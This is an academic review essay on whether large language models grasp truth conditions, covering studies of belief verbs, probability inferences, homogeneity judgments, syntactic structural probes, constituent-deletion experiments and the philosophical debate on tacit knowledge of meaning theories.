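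Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, tested this explanation on ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. For "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", the models were right 48.3% of the time when the claim was false. Telling them not to check the facts raised this to 80.7%, and telling them to check lowered it to 37.2%. The effect of a claim's truth also depended on the verb, with accuracy 50 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones with "I vaguely remember", but 14 points lower with "I seriously doubt". Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can confirm beliefs but confuse this task with fact-checking.

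The right answer to Nguyen and Salim's belief questions was always "yes", so a model that always said "yes" would score 100%. The instruction not to check facts may just have made the models more likely to say "yes". Nguyen and Salim guarded against this in another experiment, which reduced Llama 3.1 8B's attention to the claim while it was answering. Its accuracy on false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%, while its accuracy at recognising the same claims as false fell only from 83% to 80%. The other models improved little or not at all. A good check on the instruction's effect would be to add questions whose answer is "no", such as whether someone who has just said "I doubt that Ben is a pilot" believes that Ben is one.

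A model that grasps what would make a sentence true should be able to suppose that the sentence is true and work out what follows. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) describes a method that asks a model for reasons on the assumption that a claim is true, and again on the assumption that it is false. Given "The capital of Australia is Sydney", a knowledgeable model may insist on Canberra both times, and the method treats this as a sign of reliability. People often want a model to correct false claims, but a test of truth conditions needs the model to accept the assumption and reason from it.

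Belief tests should also include many true beliefs. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 open-weight models, found that both people and models are more likely to attribute a false belief to John when a text says "John thinks" than when it implies what he knows by describing where he looks. A model could therefore do well on a test with only false beliefs by treating "thinks" as a clue that the belief is false.

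### Probability words and answer bias

"Ada will probably be at the party" entails "Ada might be at the party", but the reverse does not hold. "Ada will probably be there" and "Ben will probably be there" do not together entail "Ada and Ben will probably both be there". If each independently has a 60% chance of coming, the chance that both come is 36%.

In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on 14,320 yes-or-no questions they had written about thirteen such patterns, ten valid and three invalid. The open models had 270 million to 120 billion parameters, and the others were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, whose sizes are undisclosed. The researchers turned reasoning off or set it low where they could, so the results reflect quick answers.

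Many models strongly favoured "yes" or "no". Hasan and colleagues therefore measured accuracy separately for questions whose right answer was "yes" and those whose right answer was "no", and took the lower figure, which they call the competence floor. Always giving the same answer scores 0, and guessing by coin flip scores 0.5. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 0.5. Qwen3 0.6B got 54.8% of all the questions right but had a floor of 0.095, because it almost always answered "yes".

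The floor is a good defence against answer bias, but the wording of some questions makes it unfair to the strongest models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 78.5% of the time on questions that began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", but only 17.5% of the time when they began "Is it not correct that" or "Is it not valid to conclude that". Hasan and colleagues note that English speakers often use the "not" versions to invite agreement. On that reading the right answers swap, and Sonnet was right 82.5% of the time. Their main scores include a similar wording, "Does it not follow that". The floor can instead be calculated from their results for questions without any added negation:

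| Model | Floor, all questions | Floor, no added negation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.675 | 0.977 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.570 | 0.870 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.455 | 0.671 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.642 | 0.648 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.095 | 0.030 |

Hasan and colleagues point out that the two sets of scores rank the models similarly and that only ten models score above 0.5 on the second, so the bias of the weaker models is real. But the best models look much more competent. Gemma 4 31B made hardly any mistakes on the plainly worded questions.

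Sonnet's remaining weakness was accepting invalid inferences. It rejected the inference to "probably both" 96% of the time when the premises were about two people at one party, but only 56% of the time when they were about one person who would probably attend an event and probably give a presentation. People who give presentations usually attend the event, so Sonnet's answers may have reflected how likely the conclusion was instead of whether it followed from the premises.

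### One sentence in many situations

All these tests compare one sentence with another. The definition of a truth condition suggests a more direct test, which is to keep the sentence the same, describe a different situation each time, and ask whether the sentence is true there. Four situations are enough to tell apart three sentences about Ada and Ben:

| Situation | Every pilot is a swimmer | Every swimmer is a pilot | Some pilot is a swimmer |
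|---|---|---|---|
| Ada is both, Ben is neither | true | true | true |
| Ada is only a pilot, Ben is neither | false | true | false |
| Ada is only a swimmer, Ben is neither | true | false | false |
| Ada and Ben are both neither | true | true | false |

Remembered facts don't help here, because the right answer changes with the description. The test should pass a model on a sentence only if the model judges it correctly in every situation. "Every pilot is a swimmer" is true in nine of the sixteen situations, so a model that always answered "true" would get 56% of the verdicts right but fail the sentence. Someone flipping a coin would get all sixteen right once in 65,536 attempts on average. A model with 90% accuracy and independent errors would do so about 19% of the time.

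Chaturvedi and colleagues ran an early version of this test with their altered stories. When a change reversed the right answer, the accuracy of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet fell by about 20%. InstructGPT, a 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT, also failed to adjust its answers reliably. All four models are far weaker than current ones.

The last row of the table might make some people hesitate, because "every pilot is a swimmer" may seem neither true nor false if nobody is a pilot. A test that allows only two answers cannot detect this reaction.

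### When a sentence is neither true nor false

Suppose a card has five hearts on it, three red and two not. Neither "The hearts were red" nor "The hearts weren't red" is true. Many semanticists hold that each sentence is neither true nor false in this case, and call the phenomenon homogeneity. By contrast, "All the hearts were red" is false, and "Not all the hearts were red" is true.

*Neither True nor False* (Nakshbandi, An and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of these judgments called HomogeneityNLI. It has 1,000 items, ten for each of 100 scenarios. Each item describes a group in which all, none or some of the members have a property, and asks whether a sentence about the group is "True", "False" or "Neither". The sentences use "the", "all" or "some", with and without negation. The paper tests seven small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, DeepSeek 7B, Gemma 2 9B, GLM-4 9B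 and Yi-1.5 9B. Larger or newer models may behave differently.

The models did almost perfectly on the controls. In mixed groups, every model judged sentences with "all" correctly at least 96% of the time and sentences with "not all" at least 99% of the time. When the whole group was alike, they judged sentences with "the" correctly at least 95% of the time. But in mixed groups, they called both "The hearts were red" and "The hearts weren't red" neither true nor false in only 5% of scenarios on average. The best model, Gemma 2, did so in 15%, and Mistral never did. The models answered "Neither" to the positive sentence 40% of the time, but to the negated one only 8% of the time, and they called the negated one false in 84% of cases.

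Nakshbandi and colleagues tried three other prompts. One explained the rule for plural sentences, one asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one asked the model to go through the members of the group before answering. The figures are averages over the seven models:

| Prompt | Both sentences "Neither" | Both sentences "False" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 38% |
| Rule explained | 11% | 53% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1% | 55% |
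| Members listed | 14% | 32% |

The averages combine very different results from individual models. Explaining the rule raised Yi's rate of "Neither" for both sentences from 1% to 56%, but it made Llama call both sentences false in 99% of scenarios. Listing the members made models do worse on the controls, especially DeepSeek, which then got many of the easy cases wrong.

Nakshbandi and colleagues argue that the models compute the right truth conditions but assign the wrong truth values because they treat every sentence that isn't true as false. Their evidence comes from the models' step-by-step reasoning. When models called the positive sentence false, 92% of their explanations restated it as a claim about all members of the group. When they called the negated sentence false, 48% of their explanations restated it as a claim about none of the members. These restatements give the correct conditions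 for each sentence to be true.

The answers to "not all" support part of this. For mixed groups, the models nearly always labelled "Not all the hearts were red" true but rarely labelled "The hearts weren't red" true, so they distinguished the two sentences. The explanations are weaker evidence. Nakshbandi and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt mentioned "all", "some" and "none", which may have encouraged the restatements, and that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. They also analysed explanations only for answers of "False", where one would most expect the sentence to be restated as a claim about every member of the group.

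The claim that truth conditions and truth values can be separated also depends on what a truth condition includes. If every sentence is either true or false, the situations in which it is true also determine those in which it is false. If there is a third option, a theory must specify both. Suppose a model treats "The hearts weren't red" as false whenever any heart is red. Based on those answers, it could be applying the right meaning badly, or it could have a slightly different meaning, equivalent to "None of the hearts were red".

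It is also unclear how much the models differ from people. Nakshbandi and colleagues cite a study in which 23 of 25 adults rejected both sentences when they had only two possible answers. The models rejected both, by answering "False" or "Neither", in 61% to 97% of scenarios. Like people, they tolerated some exceptions. They accepted the positive sentence 25% of the time when all but one member had the property and 6% when only one did. Other work has found that adults often use a middle answer for mixed groups, but Nakshbandi and colleagues did not test people on the same items. Their prompt also told the models to act as strict logicians, and people given that instruction might avoid "Neither" too.

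The adults' answers show that the negation test needs carefully chosen sentences. A test that required opposite verdicts on "The hearts were red" and "The hearts weren't red" would classify most adults as inconsistent. Pairs such as "all" and "not all", or sentences about a single person, avoid the problem.

### Lookup tables and consistent fictions

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by searching an enormous table of possible exchanges for a suitable reply. Such a machine could pass any of these tests if its table contained the right answers. Millière and Buckner reply that language models are not literally machines of this kind, because they can memorise only a limited amount and they produce text that was not in their training data.

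A test can also make a table impractical. Suppose the fragment about Ada and Ben also has "or". Its four simple sentences, each with or without "not", give eight clauses, and a string of twenty clauses joined with "and" or "or" can be formed in more than 10^23 ways. No model could store a separate answer for each, so success on a random sample, balanced between true and false sentences, would rule out a table, though not every shallow method. Millière and Buckner describe a more sophisticated sceptic, who holds that models succeed by interpolating between memorised examples and fail on problems unlike any in their training. Answering this sceptic would require test sentences that are new in structure as well as in wording.

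Block's machine, which looks up its answers in a complete table, would still make judgments that track truth conditions, so it is an objection only to claims about how a system computes its answers.

Consistency is poor evidence that a model's answers are true or sincere, because a model can also be consistent when playing a role. A model playing a character who thinks the moon is hollow can give the same verdict on every paraphrase of that claim, reject its negation and accept whatever follows from it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses follow-up questions to check whether a model's later answers fit a false claim it made in a role. A model that fails this check probably did not believe the claim, but one that plays the role well enough would pass without believing it.

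Answers given in role-play can still be good evidence about truth conditions, because keeping up the fiction that the moon is hollow requires working out what else would be true if it were. Novelists do this without believing their stories. Role-play mainly affects tests that rely on real-world facts, and has less effect when the prompt describes the situation.

A consistent misreading of the words is harder to detect. A model that swapped the meanings of "pilot" and "swimmer" throughout would pass even the test with many situations.

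## Does a syntactic tree inside the model show that meaning is composed?

Correct answers alone do not show whether a model worked out a sentence's meaning from its parts. If it did, its internal states should reflect how the words group together, because the grouping determines the order in which a compositional theory's rules apply. Linguists draw the grouping as a tree in which each node stands for a word or phrase. The theory derives a phrase's meaning from the meanings of the nodes directly below it.

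In the fragment about Ada and Ben, "not Ada is a pilot and Ben is a swimmer" has two possible trees. If "not" applies to everything after it, the sentence is true in 12 of the 16 situations. If "not" applies only to "Ada is a pilot", the sentence is true in 4. A system that cannot identify which words group together cannot apply the rules for combining their meanings, even if it has the correct meaning for each word.

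### Two structures for one sentence

In "The pilot watched the swimmer with binoculars", the words "with binoculars" can attach to "watched", so that the pilot used the binoculars, or to "swimmer", so that the swimmer had them. Neither reading entails the other.

"Every student read a book" is ambiguous because "every" and "a" can apply in either order. On the surface reading, which follows the order of the words, each student read some book or other. On the inverse reading, there is one book that they all read. With two students and two books, there are sixteen possible situations, since each student may or may not have read each book. The surface reading is true in the nine where each student read at least one book. The inverse reading is true in seven of those nine, where both students read some book in common. The readings differ only in the other two, where each student read just one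 book and they chose different ones.

Researchers who look for trees inside models usually look for dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. The two attachments of "with binoculars" give different dependency trees, but the two readings of "every student read a book" have the same dependency tree. Linguists who represent scope with a tree need another kind of tree, in which "a book" can sit above "every student".

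### Reading a tree off distances

*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduced the structural probe, a widely used method based on the distance between two words in a syntactic tree, which is the number of links on the path between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's introduction to the method, uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". In the tree, "was" is one link from "chef" but four links from "store", even though "store" comes immediately before it. A reader who missed this might think the store was out of food.

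The probe looks for a way of transforming a model's activations so that

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ d(i, j)

Here d(i, j) is the tree distance between words i and j, hᵢ and hⱼ are their activations at one layer, B is a matrix that the probe learns, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take sentences for which linguists have already drawn trees, and count the links between every pair of words.
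2. Run the sentences through the model and record each word's activation, leaving the model's weights alone.
3. Adjust B until the squared distances match the counts as closely as possible.
4. On new sentences, compute the squared distances, join the words into the tree with the smallest total distance, and compare it with the linguists' tree.

Squared distances suit trees. If every link in the tree were a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others, the squared distance between two words would equal the number of links between them, by Pythagoras's theorem.

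Hewitt and Manning tested ELMo, a 2018 network of about 94 million parameters that is not a transformer, and two sizes of BERT. Nobody had trained these models to produce trees. The table gives the share of links that the probe recovered in newspaper sentences:

| What the probe worked from | Links recovered |
|---|---|
| No model, each word simply linked to the next | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% |
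| The same vectors passed through an untrained layer | 59.8% |
| ELMo, first trained layer | 77.0% |
| BERT-base (110 million parameters) | 79.8% |
| BERT-large (340 million parameters) | 82.5% |

The tree also occupied only a small subspace. BERT-large's activations have 1,024 dimensions, but the probe did no better when B kept more than 64 or 128.

### Does the probe find the tree or build it?

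The probe learns from trees that linguists drew, so it might learn to parse sentences itself, using whatever information the activations contain. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk by giving probes an arbitrary task. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary a rule, such as "always link this word to the first word in the sentence". No model could have learned these rules from text, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. Their results for ELMo's first layer show how easily some probes do this:

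| Task | Probe | Real task | Arbitrary task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | linear | 97.2% | 71.2% |
| Parts of speech | small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% |
| Links between words | bilinear (simpler) | 89.0% | 82.4% |
| Links between words | small neural network | 92.3% | 93.0% |

A probe that can memorise an arbitrary link for nearly every word could also memorise what each word usually attaches to, so results from the most flexible probes are weak evidence about the model. The structural probe is less open to this objection because it did very badly on ELMo's vectors without context, which would have been enough for memorising facts about individual words.

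The structural probe's scores still depend on the method as well as the model. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared the probe with an ordinary parser, a program that produces trees for sentences, that had equally few adjustable numbers. The parser recovered 11.1 percentage points more of the links in English, though it did worse on another measure. Hewitt and Manning had expected other methods to score higher, since theirs tests the strict hypothesis that distances between activations encode the whole tree. Their 82.5% therefore measures how well BERT fits that hypothesis rather than how much syntactic information BERT contains.

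A probe could also rely on meaning, linking "drank" to "coffee" because the words go together, without detecting any syntactic structure. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested two probes on grammatical nonsense in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". The probes, trained on normal sentences, did worse on nonsense for all three models (BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, none above about 1.5 billion parameters). One probe lost 15.4 percentage points on average. This matters for truth conditions because a system that chose the structure by plausibility would assign the wrong truth condition to a surprising sentence such as "The coffee drank the guest".

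More encouragingly, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, found that a word's predictability had little effect on whether the probe linked it correctly. They tested the 7-billion-parameter versions of Mistral and Llama 2, as well as BERT-large. But the probe's accuracy depended heavily on how close the words were. Placing the verb three words after its subject lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tended to link "are" to both nouns, which produced the wrong tree.

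Some of these errors probably come from the probe. Modern language models are good at choosing "are" after "the keys to the cabinet", so they must have some information about which noun is the subject, even where the probe misses it. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the probe's training sentences joined neighbouring words, and suggest that models may encode syntax in a way that no linear transformation can recover. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) drops the linear assumption, but the more flexible a probe is, the more likely it is to learn the task on its own.

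### Does the model use the structure?

Even a probe that recovered the tree perfectly would not show that the model uses it, so researchers also need to intervene on the model. Millière and Buckner report that when Lasri and colleagues (2022) erased information about grammatical number, a model became worse at matching verbs to subjects. This doesn't show that the model uses a tree, because a model that matched each verb to the nearest noun would also rely on number. A model would need structure to match the verb to "keys" rather than "cabinet" after a phrase like "the keys to the cabinet".

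Millière and Buckner cite two other results that bear more directly on structure. Ahuja and colleagues (2025) trained models only on text in which every subject was next to its verb. Such text fits the rules "match the verb to the subject" and "match the verb to the nearest noun" equally well, yet the models correctly matched the verb to the subject when other words came between them. Researchers have also identified circuits (parts of a network that cause a particular behaviour) for agreement and for filler-gap dependencies, as in "Which book did the teacher say the student read?", where "which book" is the object of "read", much later in the sentence. They found these circuits in open models with fewer than ten billion parameters.

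According to a popular theory, a phrase like "which book" moves to the front of a question through intermediate stops at the edges of clauses, and people's reading shows signs of these stops. *Successive-cyclic movement in humans and neural language models* found no human-like sensitivity to them in three GPT-style models and concluded that the models rely on shallow cues. This result counts less against the idea that models compose meanings than against the idea that they process syntax as people do, because the truth condition depends on which verb "which book" belongs to, and a model could get that right without the intermediate stops.

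The link from agreement to meaning is also indirect. "The keys to the cabinet is rusty" is ungrammatical, but readers still know what is rusty. A model's circuit for choosing between "is" and "are" might play no part in answering "What is rusty?" Researchers could test this by disabling the circuit and asking the model the question. If it then answered "the cabinet", the circuit would be serving both grammar and interpretation.

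*The Structural Sources of Verb Meanings Revisited* found that syntactic structure mattered more than which words occur together in determining how language models represent verbs. This finding concerns how models learn the meanings of words, and a model could learn those meanings well without combining them correctly.

### Phrases that stand on their own

If a model is compositional, it should build its representation of a phrase mainly from the words in that phrase. In *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, Murty and colleagues (2022) test this without using trees drawn by linguists. They compare a model's representation of a string of words in its sentence with its representation when the model can use only the string itself. If "the red car" is a unit for the model and "bought the red" is not, the two representations should differ less for "the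 red car" than for "bought the red", which has been cut off from "car". An algorithm then finds the "tree projection", the tree whose phrases are most self-contained.

They applied this to small transformers that they trained on three tasks of converting one sequence into another. On all three tasks, the models became more tree-like during training, and on two the trees moved closer to the correct syntax. Among models that did equally well on familiar kinds of sentences, the more tree-like ones did better on new combinations.

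This comes closer than a structural probe to testing the claim about computation, because it measures what each phrase's state depends on. The evidence is still correlational, and researchers would need to make a model less tree-like to see whether it generalises worse. Large language models are also harder to assess, because the meaning of "the bat" can properly depend on the rest of the sentence, so a change in the phrase's state could reflect good interpretation instead of a failure to compose.

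### Deleting words

In *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024) looked for evidence of trees in behaviour, using a puzzle that models were unlikely to have seen. In the puzzle, John shortens "She had an idea" to "She had", and the participant has to guess how he would say "We put some orders together". The answer "We put together" deletes "some orders", which is a constituent (a phrase with its own node in the tree), while "We put some" deletes "orders together", which is not a constituent.

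Most of the experiments used the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed. In one experiment, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 1 Pro and Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) gave broadly similar results. All of these models are far behind current ones. The published version had 372 human participants, who spoke Chinese, English or both.

After one example, people and GPT-3.5 both deleted constituents more often than chance. On simple sentences with the same structure in both languages, people did so 93% of the time in English and 97% in Chinese, while GPT-3.5 did so 87% of the time in English but only 43% in Chinese. The published supplement to *Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation* (2025) reports that a GPT-2 network not trained on ordinary text needed about a hundred examples to delete constituents as often as GPT-3.5 did after one.

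Liu and colleagues then reconstructed whole trees by pairing each sentence with many different examples. Suppose participants given "John found the cat" delete "the cat" 53% of the time, "found the cat" 44% and "John found" 3%. A tree that groups "found" with "the cat" accounts for 97% of these deletions, while a tree that groups "John" with "found" accounts for 56%. For real sentences, the best trees accounted for about 80% of deletions, both for people and for GPT-3.5.

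The study drew several objections:

- **The model may have read about trees.** GPT-3.5's training data could have included the test sentences with their trees. According to the journal's *Peer Review File* (2025), Liu and colleagues replied with new nonsense sentences, such as "The obvious summer lies on the retrieval". GPT-3.5 still preferred to delete constituents, but it often refused to answer. One referee thought the lower rate showed that syntax and word meaning were intertwined.
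- **The puzzle is not ordinary language use.** People might solve it with grammar they learned at school. Liu and colleagues answered that the results show only that a tree can influence behaviour in this task, and that probes are better suited to studying ordinary processing.
- **A phrase is not a tree.** A reader commenting on Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring* (2025) noted that someone could pick out a single cohesive chunk without representing how the whole sentence is nested.

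The reconstructed trees partly answer the last objection, since participants deleted "the cat" on some occasions and the larger phrase containing it on others. But the algorithm combines all the answers into one tree, so the model may not have represented the whole tree on any one occasion.

### Attachment and scope as tests

Liu and colleagues also used ambiguous sentences, with words chosen so that only one attachment made sense. In "The pilot watched the swimmer with a snorkel", for example, "the swimmer with a snorkel" should be a constituent. If the sentence ends in "with binoculars", that phrase should attach to "watched" instead. If a model's tree reflected its interpretation, the model should delete "the swimmer with a snorkel" more often than "the swimmer with binoculars".

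GPT-3.5 instead deleted such strings slightly more often when they did not form a sensible phrase. Plausibility had no significant effect on native English speakers, who surely understand such sentences. People can apparently do the task without considering meaning, so it cannot show whether the model's tree guides its interpretation. A better test would describe who had the binoculars and ask whether the sentence is true.

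Evidence about scope is also weak. *Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language* (2023) gave a model the sentence "Every senator in a key electoral state voted for the amendment" and asked how many states it was about. The model answered as if there were one state, but most people would think of several. The paper concludes that statistical models cannot make such inferences. A few wrong answers from 2023 cannot support this conclusion, and a model that picks the less likely reading may still be able to tell the readings apart.

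Matching people's preferences would not be enough either. *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (2025) compares models with people on sentences such as "A child climbed every tree", and notes that English speakers generally prefer the surface reading. A model that always applied "a" and "every" in the order they appeared would match this preference without deriving the other reading.

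In the situations with two students and two books, "A student read every book" is a better test of the inverse reading than "Every student read a book." A model's acceptance of "Every student read a book" cannot reveal the inverse reading, because whenever that reading is true, the surface reading is true too. Suppose Ada read only the first book and Ben only the second. "A student read every book" is then false on its surface reading, because no student read both books, but true on its inverse reading, because somebody read each of them. A model that accepted the sentence here and also generated an explanation that it was false in another sense would be separating the readings.

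Asking a model to write out each reading formally would make its answer easier to check. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a requirement that rovers avoid a hazardous area. This could mean that each rover can guarantee avoiding some area, possibly a different one for each, or that they can all guarantee avoiding the same area. The first reading does not imply the second, so a formula for the first would be wrong for someone who needs the second.

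### Grouping without interpreting

An ordinary parser can produce an accurate tree for "Every pilot is a swimmer" without representing anything about pilots or what "every" means. It would give "Some pilot is a swimmer" a tree of the same shape. The tree determines where a semantic theory's rules apply, but it does not contain those rules.

The distances that a structural probe recovers contain even less. In "Ada admires Ben", each name is one link from the verb and two links from the other name. The same is true of "Ben admires Ada". The distances also change in some cases where the truth condition does not:

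| Comparison | Truth conditions | Distances in the dependency tree |
|---|---|---|
| "Ada admires Ben" and "Ben admires Ada" | different | same |
| "Ada admires Ben" and "Ben is admired by Ada" | same | different |
| "Every student read a book", on its two readings | different | same |
| "The pilot watched the swimmer with binoculars", on its two readings | different | different |

*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) extends the structural probe to recover the direction and type of each link, such as subject or object. This information would distinguish "Ada admires Ben" from "Ben admires Ada", but it would not determine the scope of "every" and "a".

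*Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?* compares a model's states for pairs of similar sentences. Some pairs change the syntax but keep who acts on whom, while others keep the syntax but swap the two people. A model passes only if its states are more similar for the first kind of pair than for the second. This is stricter than truth conditions require, because a model could record who did what to whom in a small part of its activations while the rest mostly reflected syntax.

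Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026), in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, scanned the brains of 30 people while each read 108 sentences designed to separate sentence structure from word meaning. The eight transformers they tested poorly captured how word order affected brain activity. This is evidence that the models do not organise sentence meanings as people do, but two systems could organise meanings differently and still assign the same truth conditions.

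### Interpreting without a tree

A language model might use the grouping of words as it computes without holding a complete tree at any one layer. Similarly, a calculator can work out 2 × (3 + 4) without storing the whole expression. It stores "2 ×", adds 3 and 4, and then multiplies. It follows the brackets, but a probe of its memory at the end would find only the number 14. *Derivational Probing* (2025) tracks how syntactic structure builds up across layers, which could detect some cases that a probe of a single layer would miss.

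Unlike a single tree, a network can also leave the structure of an ambiguous sentence unresolved. After "The dog found", the dog may have found something, or someone may have found the dog, as in "The dog found in the park was muddy". *Finding structure during incremental speech comprehension* measures how deep BERT places the verbs in such sentences as they unfold. In a standard tree, "found" and "walked" have the same depth if the structure is the same, but the depth measured from BERT can also reflect how likely each structure is given the verb.

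Semantic theories also differ in how they use trees. *A Proof-Theoretic Approach to Scope Ambiguity in Compositional Vector Space Models* (Wijnholds, 2018) derives both readings of sentences like "Every man loves some woman" as different proofs in a logical system, and gives each reading a meaning made of vectors. Other theories derive the inverse reading of "Every student read a book" with a choice function, which picks one member of a set. The sentence then means that every student read the book the function picks, and "a book" does not have to move above "every student" in the tree. These theories still need rules that apply in a definite order, so a model must still track structure, but they make it unreasonable to require one particular tree.

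It is fairer to require that whatever encodes the grouping also controls the interpretation. Researchers could use many other sentences to find how activations differ when a phrase attaches to a noun rather than a verb. They could then make the same change to the activations while a model processes "The pilot watched the swimmer with binoculars". If the model switched its answer about who had the binoculars, and its other answers stayed the same, it would be using the grouping to interpret the sentence, whether or not its activations looked like a tree.

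## Does the computation inside the model follow the structure of a semantic theory?

Two semantic theories can agree about the truth condition of every sentence in a language and still describe different ways of working it out. The philosopher Gareth Evans illustrated this in 1981 with a language of 100 sentences, each combining one of ten names with one of ten predicates. If "a" stands for John and "F" means bald, the sentence "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald. One theory of this language lists all 100 sentences with their truth conditions. Another has a clause for each of the twenty words and a rule that a sentence is true if whatever the name stands for satisfies the predicate. Nobody could tell from a speaker's verdicts on the 100 sentences which theory describes what goes on inside the speaker. Nor could anyone tell this from a language model's verdicts, even if a syntactic tree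 can be recovered from its activations.

### Learning, forgetting and revising

Evans thought that other evidence could decide between the theories. Wright (1986) explains in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* that Evans took a theory of meaning to describe a speaker's dispositions, by which he meant underlying states that cause the behaviour. The list requires 100 such states, while the compositional theory requires twenty, one for each word. On the compositional theory, the speaker understands each sentence through two of these states, and each state contributes to the understanding of ten sentences.

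This difference should show up in how people learn and forget the language. Ten sentences can include every name and every predicate once. A learner who can tell names from predicates could work out each word's contribution from those ten and then understand the other ninety. Someone building a list would have to learn all 100. A speaker who lost the state for "a" would lose all ten sentences containing it together, whereas a speaker with a list could lose one sentence at a time.

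Evidence from learning and loss doesn't distinguish the compositional theory from a similar one that builds the rule of combination into each predicate's clause instead of stating it separately. According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), the philosopher Martin Davies proposed to distinguish the two theories by how speakers revise their understanding. Suppose a speaker decides that putting a name with a predicate denies the predicate of the thing named. If the speaker has a separate rule, changing it once changes how they understand all 100 sentences. If the rule is part of each predicate's clause, the speaker has to make ten changes, and could make one without the others.

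Davies generalised these tests into what philosophers call the mirror constraint. Whenever a theory uses one clause to derive the truth conditions of several sentences, the speaker must have one state that helps explain how they understand all those sentences.

Neither Evans nor Davies required speakers to believe the theory. A rat that has been sick after eating a food will avoid it, but a person who believes the food is poisonous can also keep it from their children or feed it to an enemy. Evans thought a speaker's state for "a" was more like the rat's, because it is used only in speaking and understanding, and he called such states tacit knowledge. Waights Hickman (2020), in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, argues that speakers can use their knowledge of meaning as a reason for what they say, and that it is therefore knowledge in the full sense. *Tacit knowledge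 of theories of meaning?* holds instead that Evans's states are not knowledge at all. The claim that a model computes truth conditions from the parts of sentences doesn't depend on whether such states are knowledge, because it requires only that the model has them and uses them in that computation.

### A list that fails like a theory

Davies himself described a speaker who has the list but forgets sentences in the same pattern as someone who has the compositional theory. The speaker stores the 100 entries in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Each cell needs two nutrients to survive, one delivered along its row and the other along its column, so a blockage in the row for "a" destroys the entries for all ten sentences containing "a". A doctor who studied only the losses would wrongly conclude that the speaker had a separate state for each word.

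Davies answered that the supply of nutrients has nothing to do with the information in the cells, and that revision would show this. If the speaker learned that "Fa" was really about Harry, they would correct one cell, and the other nine sentences containing "a" would still be about John. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* asks why somebody could not invent a similar mechanism for revisions. Such a mechanism might detect when a cell changes from John to Harry and make the same change along the row. But it would have to pick out the part of each entry that comes from "a" and keep it the same in all ten, which is most of what a clause for "a" is supposed to do.

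Wright objected to the whole approach. If causal evidence shows that one state is involved in understanding every sentence with "a" in it, we can keep the list and add that fact about the speaker's brain. The addition mentions the word "a" but not John. So on Wright's view, the evidence may show only that the speaker is sensitive to syntax, and it gives us no reason to attribute a clause about what "a" refers to. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* reports Alexander Miller's reply that a theory counts as a theory of meaning if we judge it by whether it yields the right meanings for sentences, whatever its clauses seem to be about.

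The objection is strongest against evidence from loss. The claim that some state is involved in all the sentences with "a" predicts which sentences will fail together, but not what they would come to mean if the state changed. The clause "'a' stands for John" does predict this. If we change the state so that "a" stands for Harry, "Fa" should become true if and only if Harry is bald, and the other nine sentences with "a" should change to match. Wright could add further causal facts to the list until it made the same predictions, but the additions would then just restate the clause. No such experiment can establish that the state is about John himself, since systematically permuting people would leave every prediction unchanged.

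Wright also noticed that the compositional theory has twenty-one clauses, while Evans described only twenty states. If the states for "a" and "F" already lead a speaker to understand "Fa", the rule of combination adds nothing. Wright preferred to compare a theory of meaning to a theory of how pigeons find their way home. We first devise a program that would get a pigeon home, then investigate how the bird's nervous system carries it out. The parts of the program need not match the parts of the bird one to one. Miller (1997), in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that this alternative presupposes the mirror constraint instead of replacing it. Wright's looser matching seems right for neural networks, where a word's contribution may be spread over thousands of numbers in several layers, but the matching needs some constraint, because otherwise almost any system would carry out almost any program.

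### Can a neural network meet Davies's conditions?

In 1990 Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge of a rule and concluded that typical neural networks fail one of them. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can meet all three. The conditions are:

- **Semantic description.** The system's inputs and outputs must represent something.
- **Causal systematicity.** Inputs that share a meaningful part must go through a shared internal cause.
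- **Syntactic structure.** Those inputs must also share some property that leads the system to process them alike. (Davies used "syntactic" for physical properties of the input, not for grammar.)

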